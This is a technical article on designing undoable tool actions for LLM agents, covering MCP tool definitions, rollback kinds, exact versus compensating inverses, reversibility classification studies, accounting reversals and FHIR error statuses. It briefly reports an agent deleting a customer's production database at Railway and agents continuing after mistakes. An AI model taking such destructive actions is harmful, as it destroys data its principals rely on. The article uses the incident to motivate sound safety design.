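# Reversible Actions for LLM Agents: Exact and Compensating Undo in Tool Design

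## How agents act through tools, and what undoing an action means

Reversible action design is the practice of pairing each action a software agent can take with a second action, its *inverse*, that undoes it. These agents use a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text, to decide what to do next. They edit files, update customer records, send messages and make payments, and some of those changes turn out to be mistakes. Some actions have no acceptable inverse. Where one exists, it may restore the earlier state exactly, as when an agent gives a renamed file its old name back, or it may only compensate for the change. A refund, for example, returns the customer's money, but the card processor may keep its fee.

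Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a function, with a name, a description and typed arguments, that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. Ordinary software around the model runs the loop. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, call this software the harness. The harness sends the model a text, called the *context*, that contains the instructions, the actions so far and their results. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

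The model emits a structured request, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour. This matters for undo because ordinary code sits between every choice the model makes and its effect on the world. That code can save the old value before changing it, refuse the call, or record how to reverse it.

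### What the model knows about a tool

The harness puts the definitions of the available tools into the context with the user's request, and the model writes the name of one tool and its arguments. Each definition includes a *schema*, a machine-readable description that gives each argument's name and type and marks which ones are required. A weather tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has a single required argument, `location`, which is text described in the schema as a city name or zip code. The model can use that description and the user's question to fill in "New York".

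A schema constrains the form of a tool call but does little to ensure that the call is correct. A customer ID with the right number of digits passes the schema check even if it doesn't belong to the intended customer.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its documentation compares to a USB-C port, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it so that each new data source would no longer need its own custom integration (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Whoever runs a service offers its tools through a *server*, and the AI application connects to that server as a *client*. The client sends a `tools/list` message to fetch the tool definitions and a `tools/call` message to use a tool.

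The July 2026 version of the specification gives a tool definition a name, a description and an input schema, along with a few optional fields. The most relevant to undo is "annotations", which indicates whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with external systems. The cautious default is to treat a tool without annotations as one that writes and may destroy data. These properties are only hints, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog stresses, and the specification requires clients to distrust them unless they trust the server. The definition has no field for an inverse action, so it explains how to recover destroyed data only if the developer included that in the free-text description.

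### One call, from request to changed record

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop with a new address, and the shop's agent has a tool called `update_customer_address`, whose definition the client has already fetched. The model receives the customer's message and outputs a request with the tool's name and two arguments, customer number 1042 and the new address. The client may then show the request to a member of staff. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but does not require applications to allow this.

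The client then sends the request to the shop's MCP server. The server checks the arguments against the schema, checks that the caller has permission, and sends the shop's database a command that overwrites the address in row 1042. The server then returns the text "Address updated" with an error flag set to false. The client adds this result to the context, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

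The row no longer contains the old address, and the tool returned only a confirmation. Nobody can restore the old address unless the agent looked up the record beforehand or the shop keeps a change log or a backup.

The error flag also stays false for many of the mistakes that call for an undo. MCP uses it for failures such as a badly formed date or a service that does not respond. If number 1042 belongs to another customer with the same surname, every step above still succeeds and the flag is false, so the action looks successful to the agent.

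### Three things called rollback

When someone at the shop notices the wrong address, they will naturally ask to "roll it back". In agent software, that phrase can mean any of three operations, only one of which will help.

One is to return the agent's conversation or memory to an earlier point. Suppose a staff member rewinds the conversation to just before the customer's message arrived. The tool call disappears from the context, so the model has no record of having made a change, but row 1042 still holds the wrong address. The shop is arguably worse off now, because an agent that starts again and looks up the record will take the wrong address for the original one. Guo and colleagues make the general point that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update.

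Another approach is to restore a workspace from a snapshot. Many agents work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs, and the harness can save a copy of it to restore later. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides a sandbox's state into the files on disk and the memory of the running processes, and points out that restoring only one leaves the two inconsistent. For example, a program may keep using the contents of a file that no longer exists. The paper criticizes two well-known coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, for resetting their files with the version-control system Git without restoring the processes.

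Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a menu that lets the user restore the conversation, the code, or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, restoring the code reverts only edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools. It does not undo changes or deletions that the agent made by running shell commands.

The shop needs the remaining operation, which is undoing an effect in an outside system. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's workspace doesn't change row 1042 or remove an email from someone's inbox. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), which presents a rollback system based on file snapshots, acknowledges that its snapshots cannot "un-send" a request that has already gone to a web service. If the agent has started a rented cloud server, rolling back has to include a new call to the provider to shut it down.

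Confusing the operations can itself cause damage. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. Restoring only the workspace removes the report but leaves the database changes in place, so the owner has altered data and no record of what was altered.

Planarian offers a single rollback command for both local state and remote services. It restores local files and processes from a snapshot. For remote services, it keeps a list of *compensating actions*, operations that reverse earlier changes, and runs them during a rollback. With a database, a go-between program saves the original row values in the same step that changes them, which the address tool failed to do. Planarian also reports to the model what it has restored, because otherwise the context would describe changes that no longer exist.

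This works as long as suitable compensating actions exist and succeed when run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) states this condition for Planarian in its comparison of recovery systems. It also found that none of the systems removes the need to reconcile effects already released to external services.

Research has paid this problem little attention. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions and found that 27 offered any rollback mechanism. That count covers reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing a committed outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider it almost certainly too high for outside effects alone. Their corpus leans towards agent memory, so the figure is weak evidence about commercial services, many of which have had cancel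 and refund functions for decades.

### Where undo came from

Undo began as a convenience for people editing text. In 1968 a group at Brown University under Andy van Dam developed FRESS, an early system for writing and linking documents on a mainframe. In Brown University's *Where meter meets mainframe* (2016), van Dam says he believes FRESS had the world's first undo command, and he calls undo the most important element of any system because it removes the fear of experimenting. Undo is easy in an editor because the program holds the whole document and can keep the earlier version, and usually nobody else has acted on the text in the meantime.

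Databases have many users at once, so they need to separate provisional changes from final ones. They do this with the *transaction*, which PostgreSQL's *Transactions* describes as a bundle of steps that either all happen or all fail to happen. The usual example is moving money between two accounts, where the withdrawal should not happen without the deposit. Other transactions cannot see the intermediate states. At *commit*, the database makes the whole bundle permanent. Before commit, a rollback command can cleanly discard all the changes because nobody else has relied on them.

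After a transaction commits, that option is gone. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, stated a rule that still holds, that only further transactions can alter the effects of a committed one. An employer who has underpaid someone, for example, corrects the error with a second payment for the difference. Gray called such corrections compensating transactions and traced the idea to older practices. Parties to a bad contract make a further agreement, and a bookkeeper who finds an error leaves the entry alone and adds a correcting one. Gray also distinguished "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which nobody can undo.

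Later database research built on this. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* treats compensation as a range, from traditional undo to actions designed for one application. The same line of research includes the *saga*, a procedure for compensating a series of committed steps.

The database commits the address change almost at once. By default, PostgreSQL treats each statement as its own transaction and commits it when it succeeds, according to the manual page PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*. By the time the model receives "Address updated", the database can no longer roll back the change, and the warehouse may already have printed a label. Restoring the old address is a new action that requires the old value and permission to write, and someone should check that the customer has not changed the address again since.

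For a short task in one database, the shop might be able to hold the transaction open until the agent finishes. But an open transaction can block other users from the same rows, and an agent's task may run for hours. The task may also involve an email provider and a payment company, which the shop's database transaction does not cover. In 1981, Gray already listed transactions that last for days or months as a topic for further study.

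### Why agents make an old problem sharper

An agent chooses its calls while it runs, based on its interpretation of a request, and that interpretation can be wrong even when every call is valid. A conventional script can also overwrite the wrong record, but a programmer chose each of its calls in advance, knew why it was there and could test it.

Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* shortly after a customer's agent deleted a production database at the hosting company Railway. In Railway's view, agents work faster than people, take more turns, and act in ways more loosely connected to what someone asked for. A person who notices a mistake will usually stop and get help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse while trying to fix them. These are one company's impressions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with Guo and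 colleagues' concern that an agent running commands without human review can break a live system before the user notices.

In a long sequence of actions, a mistake noticed late takes more work to repair. After entering the wrong address, the shop's agent may redirect a parcel and email a confirmation before anyone notices, which leaves three things to repair in three different systems.

Whether a user could undo the deletion also depended on the interface. Railway's API, the set of calls through which other programs use the service, had always carried out any properly authenticated request immediately. That suits deployment scripts, whose developers want commands to run as soon as they are issued. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours. The agent used the API, which had no way to undo the deletion until that week. Abdelwahab reports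 that Railway recovered the customer's data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

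## Telling an exact inverse from a compensating one

Suppose the shop had kept a copy of the old address, and a staff member now writes it back into row 1042. This is an exact inverse if the shop compares only the address column, which again holds its old value. It only compensates for the mistake if the shop also compares the column that records when the row last changed, because that value is now different. The warehouse may also have a parcel with the wrong label, which writing the address back doesn't correct.

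### Two definitions

Let *s* be the state of the system before an action *a*. Then *a(s)* is the state after the action, and *u(a(s))* is the state after the inverse *u* has also run. The designer declares a set of *observables*, the parts of the state to compare, such as certain columns, files or settings. The inverse is *exact* if every observable has the same value in *u(a(s))* as in *s*.

The inverse is *compensating* if at least one observable differs but *u(a(s))* is still a state the principal accepts. The *principal* is the person or account whose authority the agent uses. The remaining differences are the *residue*, and the designer has to list them because the principal can't accept differences without knowing about them. An action with neither kind of inverse is irreversible.

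Suppose a shop refunds a customer's $40 payment, but the card processor keeps its $1.50 fee. The observables are the customer's balance, the shop's balance and the order's status. After the refund, the customer's balance matches its value before the payment, but the shop is $1.50 poorer and the order's status is "refunded" instead of "unpaid". Most shops would accept that residue, so the refund is a compensating inverse.

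Whether an inverse is exact or compensating depends on which values count as observable. If the address is the only observable, writing the old address back is exact. If the shop also counts the time of the last change, the same inverse is compensating, because that time is now different. If it counts the change log, that differs too, because it has two extra entries. Adding an observable can turn an exact inverse into a compensating one but never the reverse, because it only adds another value that has to match.

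The word "exact" stops being useful when the list of observables is too short or too long. With no observables, every action has an exact inverse, which is to do nothing. If the observables include every byte on the disk and everything anyone remembers, almost no action has one. A sensible list contains whatever some person or program relies on. Customers will not care when their row last changed, but a nightly job that copies recently changed rows to the warehouse relies on that time.

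### The starting state matters too

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, defined reversible actions well before LLM agents. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, give the definition for STRIPS, a simple language for planning problems. A state in STRIPS is the set of facts currently true. An action can run only when its preconditions are true, and it deletes some facts and adds others.

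Let *S* be a set of possible starting states. An action is *uniformly S-reversible* if one fixed sequence of actions, the *reverse plan*, restores the starting state after the action runs from any state in *S* where it can run. The facts are the observables. The definition also requires specifying the states *s* for which *u(a(s)) = s* should hold, which the formula leaves implicit.

A toy domain from the paper has a single fact, *f*, and two actions. One action deletes *f* and can run only when *f* is true. The other adds *f* and can always run. Deleting *f* is reversible because *f* must have been true beforehand, so adding it back always restores the original state.

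Adding *f* is harder to reverse. If *f* was false, deleting it afterwards restores the starting state. If *f* was already true, adding it changed nothing, and deleting it afterwards removes a fact that was true before the action. Both starting states lead to the same state, so no single reverse plan can lead back to both. The action is uniformly reversible only if *S* excludes one of them.

Overwriting an address loses information in the same way, because the resulting row is the same whatever the old address was. A call could restore any given old address, but the agent cannot tell which one to restore. It needs *prior-state capture*, which means saving, before the action runs, the information that its inverse will require.

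For a real tool, *S* is usually a condition such as "the order has not shipped". In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) ran workshops in which 12 specialists revised a classification of what actions in phone apps can do and found a three-step scale of reversibility too coarse. A customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message only within a short period, such as two minutes.

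An agent could in principle search for its own reverse plan, but the search can become impractically long as the domain grows. Faber and colleagues note that deciding whether an action has a reverse plan that works from every state is NP-complete, even when the plan's length is limited. Restricting the starting states with a formula makes the problem harder still. This difficulty is one reason to have the designer declare the inverse. For most business software, a better reason is that the designer knows things about the service that aren't in any list of tools.

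### Sorting actions into classes

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply similar ideas to LLM agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file or querying a database.
- *Reversible* actions have an inverse such that running the action and then the inverse equals the identity, the operation that changes nothing. Creating a file and then deleting it is one of their examples, and setting and unsetting a flag is another.
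- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a booked ticket and pay a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one with a prohibitive cost. The examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

Some of these labels can mislead. "Idempotent" normally means that repeating an action has no further effect, and Zhai and colleagues' formula for the class expresses this. The address update satisfies the formula, since writing the same address twice has the same result as writing it once, but the first write changes the stored address. A designer should follow their wording, which requires no change at all, rather than the formula. Setting a flag has the same problem as adding *f* in the planning example,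 because unsetting it is an exact inverse only if the flag was unset before.

Whether an action is compensable depends partly on the user. By definition, the result of undoing it must be acceptable under their *new* specification, meaning what they want after changing their mind. If someone books a flight and then decides to travel a day later, cancelling for a fee may be acceptable, but not if their new instruction is to spend nothing.

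Zhai and colleagues use these classes to derive what they call the Irreversibility Cost Principle. When the user's new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done, the agent can undo a reversible action just by running its inverse. A compensable action imposes a cost that no planning method can avoid, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new instruction in full. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the principle is only as reliable as the labels on the tools. In practice, a more capable model can avoid a bad action, but the cost of undoing one that has already happened depends on the tools.

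Published schemes classify some actions differently. Zhai and colleagues treat an email followed by a correction as compensable. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate apps through their screens, similarly treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Other schemes count delivering content to outsiders as irreversible. For example, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts external side effects in an irreversible tier.

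The definitions above suggest why people could reasonably disagree about how to classify sending an email. After a correction, the recipient still knows what the first email contained. The sender will probably accept that if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but a correction achieves almost nothing if it contained everyone's salaries. "Send an email" therefore has no single class until someone states what kinds of content the tool may send.

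### Three requirements for exact restoration

The most detailed scheme comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 preprint. An action counts as exactly restorable only if it meets these requirements:

1. Somebody has recorded the prior state in full, through a version history that the principal can reach or a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can already write that state back, without another person's help.
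3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A system can meet one of these and fail the others. For example, the shop's audit log may contain the full old address while the agent's account has no permission to edit customer records. The agent then has no exact inverse, though an administrator with the right permission might.

The requirement about outsiders means that the observables include what other people know and do. If the warehouse has already shipped a parcel to the wrong house, restoring the row to its earlier value doesn't bring the parcel back. Similarly, deleting a public post doesn't change what people learned from reading it.

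Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to define one of five classes, numbered R0 to R4. They built a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The examples in the table are tools for Git and SQLite, a database that keeps its data in a single file.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | `read_query` reads rows from a SQLite database | 333 (62.1%) |
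| R1, restorable | The principal writes back a recorded prior state that no outsider has seen changed | `git_commit` records a new version of a project | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted state at a bounded cost | `create_table` adds a table to a SQLite database | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | `git_reset` clears the changes lined up for the next commit | 39 (7.3%) |
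| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or compensate for the effect | `write_query` runs a command that changes a SQLite database | 115 (21.5%) |

A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, for a particular principal in a particular environment. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool that the classifier does not recognize gets R4.

The `git_reset` example leaves the project's files alone, but adding a file again may not undo the reset if the developer had staged only some of their edits. Git keeps the contents of the next commit in a *staging area*, also called the index. A developer can stage one version of a file and then keep editing it. Adding the file again after a `git_reset` stages the later version, and in Waghmare and Sufi's tests the version staged earlier did not come back. When the developer had staged the whole file and made no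 further edits, adding it again did restore the staging area.

The scheme cautiously rates `write_query` R4 because the tool can do anything from fixing one spelling mistake to wiping a table, and the base class covers the broadest effect. The tool also commits each change before it returns, which rules out a database rollback. But when the experimenters saved the old values first, a second update restored them exactly. The scheme therefore lets a deployment lower such a call to R1 if it confirms that the old values have been saved before running the call. If the save fails, the call goes back to its original class. Saving data cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

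R3 is the least uniform class. It covers cases where someone else must do the recovery and, under a blanket rule, changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this mixture. A reader therefore cannot tell from an R3 label whether the earlier state is gone or the agent only needs to ask an administrator.

Zhai and colleagues propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. For the whole registry the ratio would be 0.68, largely because most of the tools are read-only. Of the 203 tools that are not, 31 (15%) are labelled restorable, 18 (9%) are labelled compensable and 115 (57%) are in R4.

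These figures summarize draft labels that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance, so they do not measure how often real mistakes are permanent. Classifying each tool by its broadest effect also raises the R4 share. Tool counts are a poor guide to call counts, since an agent may use one tool a thousand times and another never.

### Two inverses that turned out to leave something behind

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the labels by running tools, applying an inverse and comparing the resulting state with the original. They declared beforehand which observables they would compare. For Git, these were the commit at the tip of the branch, the staging area, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. For SQLite, they were the structure of the database and its rows, but not the physical layout of the file.

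The natural inverse of creating a table is dropping it. With an ordinary table, this restored the database in both test cases. It did not fully restore the database when the new table used AUTOINCREMENT, an option that stops SQLite from giving a new row the number of a deleted one. This requires a record of the highest number ever used in the table. According to SQLite's documentation, that number is stored in an internal table called `sqlite_sequence`, which SQLite creates automatically with the first AUTOINCREMENT table. Dropping the user's table left an empty `sqlite_sequence` table behind in both cases, and an ordinary command cannot remove it.

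The compensable label fits because few people would mind an empty internal table. A program that checks whether two databases have identical structures could still report a difference, though. The result also depends on the starting state. If the database already had another AUTOINCREMENT table, `sqlite_sequence` existed before the agent acted, and the same create-and-drop pair should leave no new table behind.

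The Git test is more troubling because the registry had labelled `git_commit` as exactly restorable. The documented undo for `git_commit` is a *soft reset*, which moves the branch back to an earlier commit and, according to the Git manual, leaves the staging area and working files unchanged. For ordinary commits, the soft reset restored all the observables.

The soft reset did not fully undo a commit that completed a merge. While a merge is in progress, Git keeps a few marker files, including one that identifies the commit the developer is merging in. Committing removes these files. In both test cases, the soft reset restored the branch tip, the staging area and the developer's files, but not the markers.

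The files look right after this undo, and the difference appears only at the next commit. Nguyen (2006) reported it to Git's mailing list in *git reset --soft a merged commit*, after undoing a merge with a soft reset and committing again without changing anything. Git recorded the new commit as an ordinary commit, not a merge, and another developer replied that the reset had undone the merge. The files still contain the combined work, but the project's history no longer shows that the two branches came together, so a later merge of the same branch may raise conflicts that somebody has already resolved.

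If Waghmare and Sufi had compared only the branch tip, the staging area and the files, the soft reset would have passed. Even the ordinary commits would have failed if the tests had also covered details such as `ORIG_HEAD`, the name under which Git's reset command stores the abandoned commit.

The merge result shows that a soft reset does not always exactly undo a commit. It does not settle whether a different procedure, such as saving the marker files before the commit, would work. The designer's simplest fix is to keep the soft reset and state that it is an exact inverse only if no merge was pending. In the planning researchers' terms, this removes from *S* the starting states in which the reverse plan fails.

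The tests covered only six tools in 16 scenarios, each run with two sets of sample text, and the experimenters chose the scenarios to probe particular claims. The results show that the residues exist, since one reproducible counterexample is enough to disprove a claim of exactness, but they don't provide an estimate of how many other labels would fail. An undo that passes such a test may still be unsafe, because restoring the initial state can erase a legitimate change that someone else made in the meantime.

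### How far people agree on the classes

Waghmare and Sufi drew 150 tools from the registry, including every tool in R1 and R2. Sufi then rated 148 of them, declining to rate two Stripe payment tools for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry in 75 cases (50.7%), which suggests that the classes are not clear enough for two people to classify tools consistently. Where they differed, Sufi's rating was nearly always more pessimistic.

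| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class | Harder to undo | Easier to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The labels at the extremes held up fairly well, but only one of the 31 tools labeled restorable kept that label. Fifteen moved to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. The registry's labels therefore look weakest on the distinction that matters most to a designer, between exact and compensating inverses.

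Part of the disagreement concerned incidental notifications. Suppose an agent closes a task on a shared project board, and the board emails everyone who follows the task. Reopening the task restores its status, but the emails have already been sent. By convention, the scheme classifies such a call by whether the principal can recover the status, and reserves R4 for calls meant to deliver content to outsiders. A reviewer who counts every notification is using a different observable and will choose a higher class.

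Another part of the disagreement was about who can perform the recovery. If a workspace administrator can restore a deleted page but the agent's account cannot, one rater may consider the page restorable and another may consider it hard to recover. They agree about how the software works but have different accounts in mind. Raters also differed over whether to consider possible tool failures.

Some differences were plain errors. For `browser_find`, the AI suggested a rating of R0, overlooking an option that writes the output to a file. This mistake is easy to make when a tool's name implies that it only searches.

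The 50.7% measures how often Sufi and the registry match, not how often the registry is correct. No one has established the correct labels for these tools, so when the two differ, either or both could be wrong. The figure also depends heavily on the sample, which contained all the troublesome middle classes but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%, but it wouldn't make any single label more reliable.

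The review also does not measure independent agreement. Sufi coauthored the scheme and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in a batch. AI also helped produce the registry, so the two sets of labels may share mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi proposed an experiment with three raters but did not run it, so they report none of the usual statistics for agreement between raters. The review is best read as a list of questions that the scheme left unsettled.

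The phone study by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence on agreement. They trained 16 annotators and had two of them label each recorded action. The "Reversibility" label described how one could undo the action, with options such as instantly, in several steps or only within a time limit. The "Roll Back Effects" label described the result of undoing it, with options such as a full return to the initial state, a remaining trace like an editing history, or new side effects like a confirmation email. The pairs agreed on "Reversibility" in 55.5% of cases and on "Roll Back Effects" in 90.5%.

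Annotators often agreed on the label closest to the distinction between exact and compensating inverses, which is encouraging. Their low agreement on reversibility may come partly from overlapping options, since retracting a message can take several steps and also have a deadline. But the percentages are not corrected for chance, and if most of the actions fell under one option, annotators would often have agreed anyway. The actions also came from phone apps, where the annotators could look at the screens, whereas someone classifying an agent's tool may have only a description and some code.

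### Classifying a tool

Much of the disagreement seems to come from unwritten assumptions. No one has yet tested whether writing them down makes raters agree, but it lets a second person see where they disagree. A designer can work through the following steps for each tool, and separately for any arguments that change what the tool does.

1. List everything a successful call changes, including log entries, notifications and automatic jobs that it sets off. If the list is empty for every permitted argument, the tool only reads and needs no inverse.
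2. Declare the observables, the starting states that the inverse must handle, and the principal who will run it. Decide at this point whether incidental notifications count.
3. Check whether the call discloses something to outsiders or leads them to act. If it does, that effect has no exact inverse. Skip to step 6.
4. Check that the tool saves all the prior state that the inverse needs, and that the principal can write it back without help. If either is missing, change the tool or skip to step 6.
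5. Run the action and the inverse from each kind of starting state, and compare the observables. If they all match, the inverse is exact under the declared conditions.
6. Otherwise, look for a further action that reaches an acceptable state, and write down its cost and its residue. If the principal accepts them, the inverse is compensating.
7. If no such action exists, or nobody knows, treat the tool as irreversible for this principal. If an administrator could reverse it, record that separately.

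A call with several effects takes the label of the effect that is hardest to undo. Whoever triggers a rollback should also see that label. *Task-State Governance* proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects it cannot compensate for, to avoid what it calls a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

The shop's `update_customer_address` fails at step 4 because it does not save the old address. If it did, and the agent's account could write that address back, the tool would have an exact inverse on the address column until someone outside acted on the change. Once a parcel is on its way to the wrong house, the best remaining option is to pay the courier to redirect it, which is a compensating inverse with the fee as its residue. If a stranger has already opened the parcel, the shop can send a replacement, and the customer must decide whether that is good enough.

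## Choosing an inverse: deletion, archival, correction records and refunds

If the address tool saves the old address, it can write that address back. Creating an order or sending an email leaves no old value to write back, so those tools need other inverses. The table covers eight common kinds of action, for cases where the call succeeded and the principal has permission to run the inverse.

| Action | Inverse | What to save | Usual residue | Undo window |
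|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an object | Delete it | The new object's ID | Log entries, sometimes a gap in a number sequence | Until something else refers to the object |
| Update a value | Write the old value back | The old value, and the record's version number after the update | A newer "last changed" time | Until someone changes the value again or acts on it |
| Delete an object | Restore it from the trash | The object, its links and its permissions | Jobs that stopped when the object disappeared | Until the trash empties |
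| Publish a page or definition | Archive or withdraw it | The version published before | Copies, and what readers remember | Always open, but of little use once people have read it |
| Post to a ledger or clinical record | Add a correction | The entry's ID and contents | The mistake and the correction both stay visible | In a ledger, often until the accounting period closes |
| Grant access | Revoke it | The access the person had before | Anything they read or copied | Always open for the permission, never for what they saw |
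| Pay by card | Void before capture, refund afterwards | The payment's ID and status | After a refund, the processing fee | For a void, usually a few days |
| Send a message | Cancel it while the system holds it, otherwise send a correction | The message and its recipients | After delivery, what the recipients know | The length of the hold |

### What the tool has to save

Restoring an old value undoes an overwrite, but it can do damage when the agent has added something. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets several agents work on the same files or servers at once. The paper distinguishes writes that replace a value, regardless of what it was, from writes that build on what is already there. CoAgent registers the inverse of every write before the write runs. For example, if an agent applies a new configuration to a cluster of servers, the inverse is to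 reapply the previous one.

Suppose the shop's agent adds a note to a customer's file. Undoing this by restoring a copy of the file saved beforehand would also remove any note that a colleague added in the meantime. The tool should instead save the new note's ID and delete only that note. Likewise, a tool that creates an order should return the order's number. If it returns only "Order created", the agent has to search for the order to undo it and may delete a similar one.

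The version number in the table protects single values from a similar accident. FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, lets a program make a write conditional on the record's version. If an agent's update turns version 7 of a record into version 8, the undo writes the old value back on the condition that the record is still at version 8. The server rejects the write if somebody has changed the record since.

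Granting access has the same problem as adding a fact that was already true. If a contractor could already read a folder before the agent granted access, revoking the grant removes the original access too. The tool needs to save the earlier permission level and restore it on undo.

### Deletion, archival or a correction record

When an agent creates something by mistake, the designer can often choose among several inverses. The choice depends mainly on who has relied on the object since.

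Deletion suits a new object that nobody has used, such as a duplicate customer account that the agent notices at once. Once an order refers to that account, deleting the account leaves the order without a customer. Some systems prevent this. Oracle's *Deletes and referential integrity* describes a health-record server that rejects requests to delete a patient while visit or medication records still refer to that patient. But HL7 lets each server decide whether to enforce such a rule, so a successful deletion doesn't prove that the object was unused. The tool should check for references itself, though it will still miss copies of the account number that a person wrote down or a program exported.

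Archival takes an object out of ordinary use but keeps it in storage, with its links and history. It suits a published questionnaire, for example, because people may already have filled it in, and deleting it would leave their answers without the questions. The health-care platform OZO changes a record's status instead of deleting it so that audit entries and tasks can still refer to it. However, every program that lists the records has to filter out the archived ones, or it will keep offering patients a withdrawn questionnaire. An archived object may also keep its name, which prevents the agent from reusing it for the replacement.

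A correction record leaves the mistaken entry in place and adds a statement that it is wrong. This is the right choice when the past must stay visible, usually because people make decisions from the record and someone may later need to see what those people saw. A correction record can't be an exact inverse if the history is among the observables, and in these systems the history is the main thing people want to protect.

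If law or professional practice requires an entry to remain, the tool should add a correction. Otherwise, archival is the safer default for anything others may have used, and deletion is fine for the rest.

### Reversing entries in accounting

Suppose the shop's agent records $900 of office supplies when the receipt was for $90. Microsoft's *Reverse journal postings and undo receipts/shipments* explains how to correct this in the company's accounting software, Business Central. The user adds a *reversing entry* with the same document number and date as the original but the opposite sign, then posts the correct entry.

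| Entry | Office supplies | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken entry | +$900 | −$900 |
| Reversing entry | −$900 | +$900 |
| Correct entry | +$90 | −$90 |
| Total | +$90 | −$90 |

The balances are the same as if the agent had been right the first time, but the ledger has three entries instead of one. Only the reversing entry is the inverse, so an agent that stops after making it has undone its mistake but left the $90 expense out of the shop's books.

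The matching date matters because accounts also have monthly totals. If the mistake happened in November and the reversal was dated December, November's expenses would stay $900 too high and December's would be $900 too low. Business Central lets users copy old lines into a new journal with opposite signs and a different date, which can cause this error if nobody checks the date.

A later event, as well as a time limit, can make an action impossible to undo. In Business Central, a user can undo the recorded receipt of a delivery only until someone posts the invoice for it. Sage Intacct, another accounting product, allows no changes to an entry in a closed period (*Edit a journal entry*). The inverse may also be impossible to undo. Business Central permits one reversal per entry, and Sage Intacct users cannot undo a reversal, though they can post a new entry to replace the one they reversed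 (*Reverse journal entries*). An agent that reverses the wrong entry therefore needs to post a new one to correct the mistake.

Sage Intacct also lets users with the right permissions delete posted entries in an open period. Designers should be wary of offering this to an agent merely because the software allows it. An auditor can see from a reversal what happened and when, but a deletion may leave only an unexplained change in the balance. Deleting a draft is less worrying, but because Sage Intacct can number drafts as users create them, it can still leave a gap in the sequence that somebody may have to explain.

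### Marking a health record "entered in error"

FHIR stores each patient, appointment, test result and so on as a separate record, called a *resource*. Many resources have a status, which can be "entered-in-error". HL7 defines this to mean that someone created the resource by accident and readers should ignore it.

Suppose an agent at a clinic records a penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's file, and a doctor reads it and prescribes a weaker antibiotic before anyone notices the error. Deleting the entry would make the prescription look like a mistake. If the agent instead marks it as entered in error, later readers will know to disregard the allergy and can still see why the doctor chose that antibiotic.

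The status "entered-in-error" describes a mistake in the record, while other statuses describe changes in the world. If a patient calls off an appointment, its status should become "cancelled". If the agent booked it for the wrong patient, the status should become "entered-in-error". A single `undo_appointment` function would need the model to specify which of these happened, and the model can get that wrong. Separate, clearly named functions would probably help.

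HL7 doesn't treat all records alike. The draft of FHIR's sixth release has a long table of what to do when a resource turns out to be an error, and these rows give a sense of the range:

| Resource | What to do if it is an error |
|---|---|
| Test result or other observation | Set its status to "entered-in-error" |
| Patient | Mark it as not active |
| Questionnaire | Set its status to "retired" |
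| Definition of a quality measure | Delete it |
| Audit event | Nothing, because nobody may update or delete it |

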